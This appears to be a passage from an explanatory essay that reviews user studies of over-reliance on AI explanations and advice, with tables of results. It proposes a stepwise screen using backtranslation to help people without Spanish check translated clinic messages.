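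People who rejected a wrong explanation without seeing the paragraphs most often did so because it contradicted itself. One explanation stated that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, after calling that same claim false. People who saw arguments for both sides mostly chose the more convincing one, which is risky when a model invents facts. The two arguments about a false claim on the baseball manager Joe Torre gave different ranks for his career wins, third and fifth. A reader with no other source can't tell which is right, and a sender would have the same problem if two arguments disagreed about Spanish grammar.

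### Evidence in the same window

In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people faced a choice much like the sender's. For each of eight claims, they could use an AI's prediction or ask for more research. They saw the prediction, the AI's certainty as a percentage, and two boxes that opened to show the evidence. One group also read an explanation of the prediction, and another read an explanation of what in the evidence had made the AI more or less certain.

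| Explanation | Right predictions used | Wrong predictions used | People who opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Of the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The explanations did not significantly change how often people used right or wrong predictions. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause over-reliance when people can see the evidence. That is possible, but for wrong predictions the difference between two groups has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so explaining the verdict could have done some harm. Every group had the evidence, so the experiment did not measure how much the evidence itself helped. Participants were fairly cautious overall, asking for more research on about 27% of the right predictions.

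The certainty percentages influence people even when unrelated to accuracy. The researchers balanced high and low certainty across right and wrong predictions, yet participants used 62.6% of the high-certainty predictions and 46.5% of the low-certainty ones.

Explanations also seem to have replaced some checking, since far fewer people opened all the evidence when they had an explanation. Even so, people checked much more than in the study by Kim and colleagues, where participants opened a source about a quarter of the time. Warren and colleagues suggest that people checked more because the evidence was in the same window, the explanations referred to it, and fact-checking may have felt more important than answering quiz questions.

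Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared evidence with explanations. An AI had used three articles about endangered animals to fill in a table of facts, such as where a study took place and what it found. The researchers made about 30% of its answers wrong. The 162 participants judged each answer using the full article, three paragraphs from it, or an LLM explanation.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The paper's text gives test statistics for wrong answers but no percentages, so the last two columns below are calculated from overall accuracy (A) and the overall acceptance rate (C). If exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers that people accepted is (0.3 − A + C)/0.6.

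| Aid | Seconds per answer | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 91% | 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 84% | 19% |
| LLM explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 98% | 60% |

People shown explanations accepted almost every right answer and more than half of the wrong ones. People shown the three paragraphs caught the most errors but rejected about one in six right answers, perhaps because the paragraphs didn't always contain the sentence that would have confirmed the answer.

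Participants who read the explanations trusted them no more than other participants trusted the articles or paragraphs. But they trusted the AI that had produced the answers more, rating their trust at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 and 4.3 in the other groups. An explanation can evidently increase people's trust in the output it describes, even when they trust the explanation no more than other sources.

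The 60% probably overstates the danger of an honest explanation. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer whether it was right or wrong. The AI sometimes disagreed anyway, and they kept those explanations. The explanations also reduced accuracy mostly on answers that summarised or combined several facts. On short facts, such as a location, the type of aid made no significant difference to accuracy.

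### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach leaves the advice as it is but stops people from adopting it at once. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and had them pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a lower-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained how much carbohydrate each would cut. It failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate in a quarter of the meals.

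Some participants saw the suggestions immediately. Others had to choose for themselves first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see them. The table combines these three slower designs. Its first column is a rough calculation from the paper's averages.

| Suggestions | AI right: person found the main source | AI wrong: person found the main source | AI wrong: person followed the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
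| None | 40% | 49% | n/a |
| Shown immediately | 72% | 8% | 64% |
| Shown after a delay, a choice or a click | 67% | 27% | 48% |

The slower designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions by 16 points and seem to have done little harm when the AI was right. But when the AI was wrong, people using these designs still did much worse than people who had no AI. They also found the slower designs more complex, and people tended to prefer and trust the AI less when they did better on the questions it got wrong. On the whole task, which included choosing a replacement, only people who said they enjoyed demanding thought improved significantly on the questions the AI got wrong.

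The three slower designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the study is not evidence for deciding first in particular. It is unclear whether deciding first would help with translation, because the participants could see the food, whereas a sender's first decision about a Spanish sentence is largely a guess. Everyone in the experiment by Ki and colleagues decided first, so the effect of that step cannot be measured from it. Deciding first did not fully protect people's right decisions, since those who then read explanations still abandoned many of them.

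### Warnings and marks of doubt

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested whether anything else might help people who have already decided. They gave 400 participants two difficult law-school reasoning questions and asked them to estimate the contents of jars in two photographs. Participants answered, saw advice from GPT-4o that the researchers had arranged to be good or bad, and then answered again.

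Some participants received plain advice. Others received advice with a reminder to verify it, advice with the model's low-probability words highlighted, or the model's argument for an answer without the answer itself. The table covers only law-school questions on which the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

| Form of the advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Gap, in points |
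|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 |
| With doubtful words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| With the answer left unstated | 58% | 37% | 21 |

Bo and colleagues conclude that such measures can reduce over-reliance but generally don't improve appropriate reliance. Highlights and unstated answers made people follow wrong advice less often, but they seem to have done the same for right advice. The researchers measure appropriate reliance by dividing the rate at which people follow right advice by the rate at which they follow wrong advice. Only the reminder raised this ratio significantly, from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). This could be due to chance, because it was the only significant result in 12 tests of the ratio and the reminder did not have the same effect on the jar estimates. But the gap between the two rates was wider with all three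 measures than with plain advice, and the study could have missed a modest improvement.

The trade-off is clearer in the jar experiment. When participants had to do the final step of the calculation themselves, the share who moved their answers at all towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%, and the share who moved them towards unhelpful advice fell from 85% to 57%. They also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had spent on their first answer. Many seem to have decided the advice was not worth the effort.

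People also couldn't rely on their confidence to detect mistakes. On the law-school questions, it rose more when they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than when they chose correctly.

A reminder is very easy to add, but Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore one that never changes. It is also of limited use for translation, because a sender who reads no Spanish needs something to check the translation against.

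### One screen for one sentence

These results suggest first asking the sender to decide, then showing her something she can compare, and only then giving an explanation. The table applies that order to the clinic message, using invented wording.

| Step | What the sender sees | Tested on translation? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. First decision | The English and Spanish sentences, a choice between "send as it is" and "ask someone bilingual first", and a confidence scale | Ki and colleagues used this step but did not compare it with showing feedback immediately |
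| 2. Comparison | Her English: "Do not go to the clinic **unless** you have trouble breathing." The Spanish, translated back: "Do not go to the clinic **if** you have difficulty breathing." A question table could replace this. | Yes, for backtranslations and question tables, each on its own; not for bold type in a backtranslation |
| 3. Explanation | Disputed words: you wrote "unless you have trouble breathing", but the Spanish says "if you have trouble breathing". Against sending: people who are short of breath would think they should stay away. For sending: the rest is accurate, and some readers might guess what you meant. | Yes, for a plain explanation on its own; not for quoting the disputed words in English or for arguing both sides |
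| 4. Final decision | The same choice and scale as in step 1 | Yes, but only after one kind of feedback |

Nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence.

The comparison in step 2 lets the sender catch a wrong explanation as well as a wrong translation, so she doesn't have to judge the explanation only by how well it is written. If she reads in the explanation that the translation is accurate, or that its only problem is its level of formality, she can point to the change from "unless" to "if". If she reads that "dificultad para respirar" means a blocked nose, the backtranslation contradicts this.

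However, a backtranslation is weaker evidence than a Wikipedia paragraph, because software produced it too, and it can hide an error like Virginia's "necesaria". If the explanation pointed out the error, she could not tell which was right, but the disagreement would be a good reason to ask someone bilingual. Ki and colleagues got the backtranslation and the explanation from different systems, which should make the two less likely to contain the same mistake.

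A model's case against sending a translation could make people hold back even more good translations than a plain explanation does. Letting the model write that it found no serious objection would probably be better. When Si and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to argue for each side, it sometimes gave the same answer both times, and participants sensibly took this as a sign that the answer was right. A second model could also check each claim in the explanation, as in one method Zhu and colleagues tested, but the sender would have to trust that model as well.

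Step 3 might even undo the benefit of step 2. In the fact-checking study, people who saw the paragraphs and a wrong explanation were right less often than people who saw only the paragraphs. Researchers could test for this by recording an extra decision between the two steps. If senders made good decisions after the backtranslation and worse ones after the explanation, designers should leave the explanation off the screen.

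### Time and unread evidence

Such a screen takes time to read, and people may skip it. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) got discouraging results when they tested an interface called *PaperTrail* with 26 researchers. It split an LLM's answers about scientific papers into separate claims, matched them to evidence in the papers, and marked those without support. Compared with ordinary citations, this lowered the researchers' trust in the model, but they edited its text no more than before. Their comments suggest that the extra information cluttered the screen, and they were working under time pressure. The amount of editing is a crude measure of reliance, though, because it doesn't show whether people corrected the right things.

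Spending more time does not guarantee more care either. In Si and colleagues' study, the time people spent was almost uncorrelated with their accuracy (0.10). Irons and colleagues excluded articles for which participants had opened too little of the supporting material, so their results show how evidence can affect people who look at it but don't show how many people would look.

But the comparison can be very short. A backtranslation of the clinic message is one sentence, and the question tables in Ki and colleagues' experiment averaged 2.65 questions. Participants judged 20 sentences twice in a median of 15 minutes, or at most about 45 seconds per sentence for both decisions. They found backtranslations and question tables no more tiring than explanations. Warren and colleagues' results suggest that most people will open evidence if it is close at hand, but that fewer do so when they have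 an explanation. This is another reason to put the explanation last.

That reply covers each part of the screen but not the whole screen, which would take longer to use than anything Ki and colleagues tested. Suppose it added 30 seconds to every message and one message in 20 contained a serious error. The sender would spend ten minutes for each serious error she could catch, which is little time for medical advice but a lot for dinner plans. The software could save time by showing the explanation only when the backtranslation differs from the English, but it would then miss errors that the backtranslation hides, such as "necesaria".
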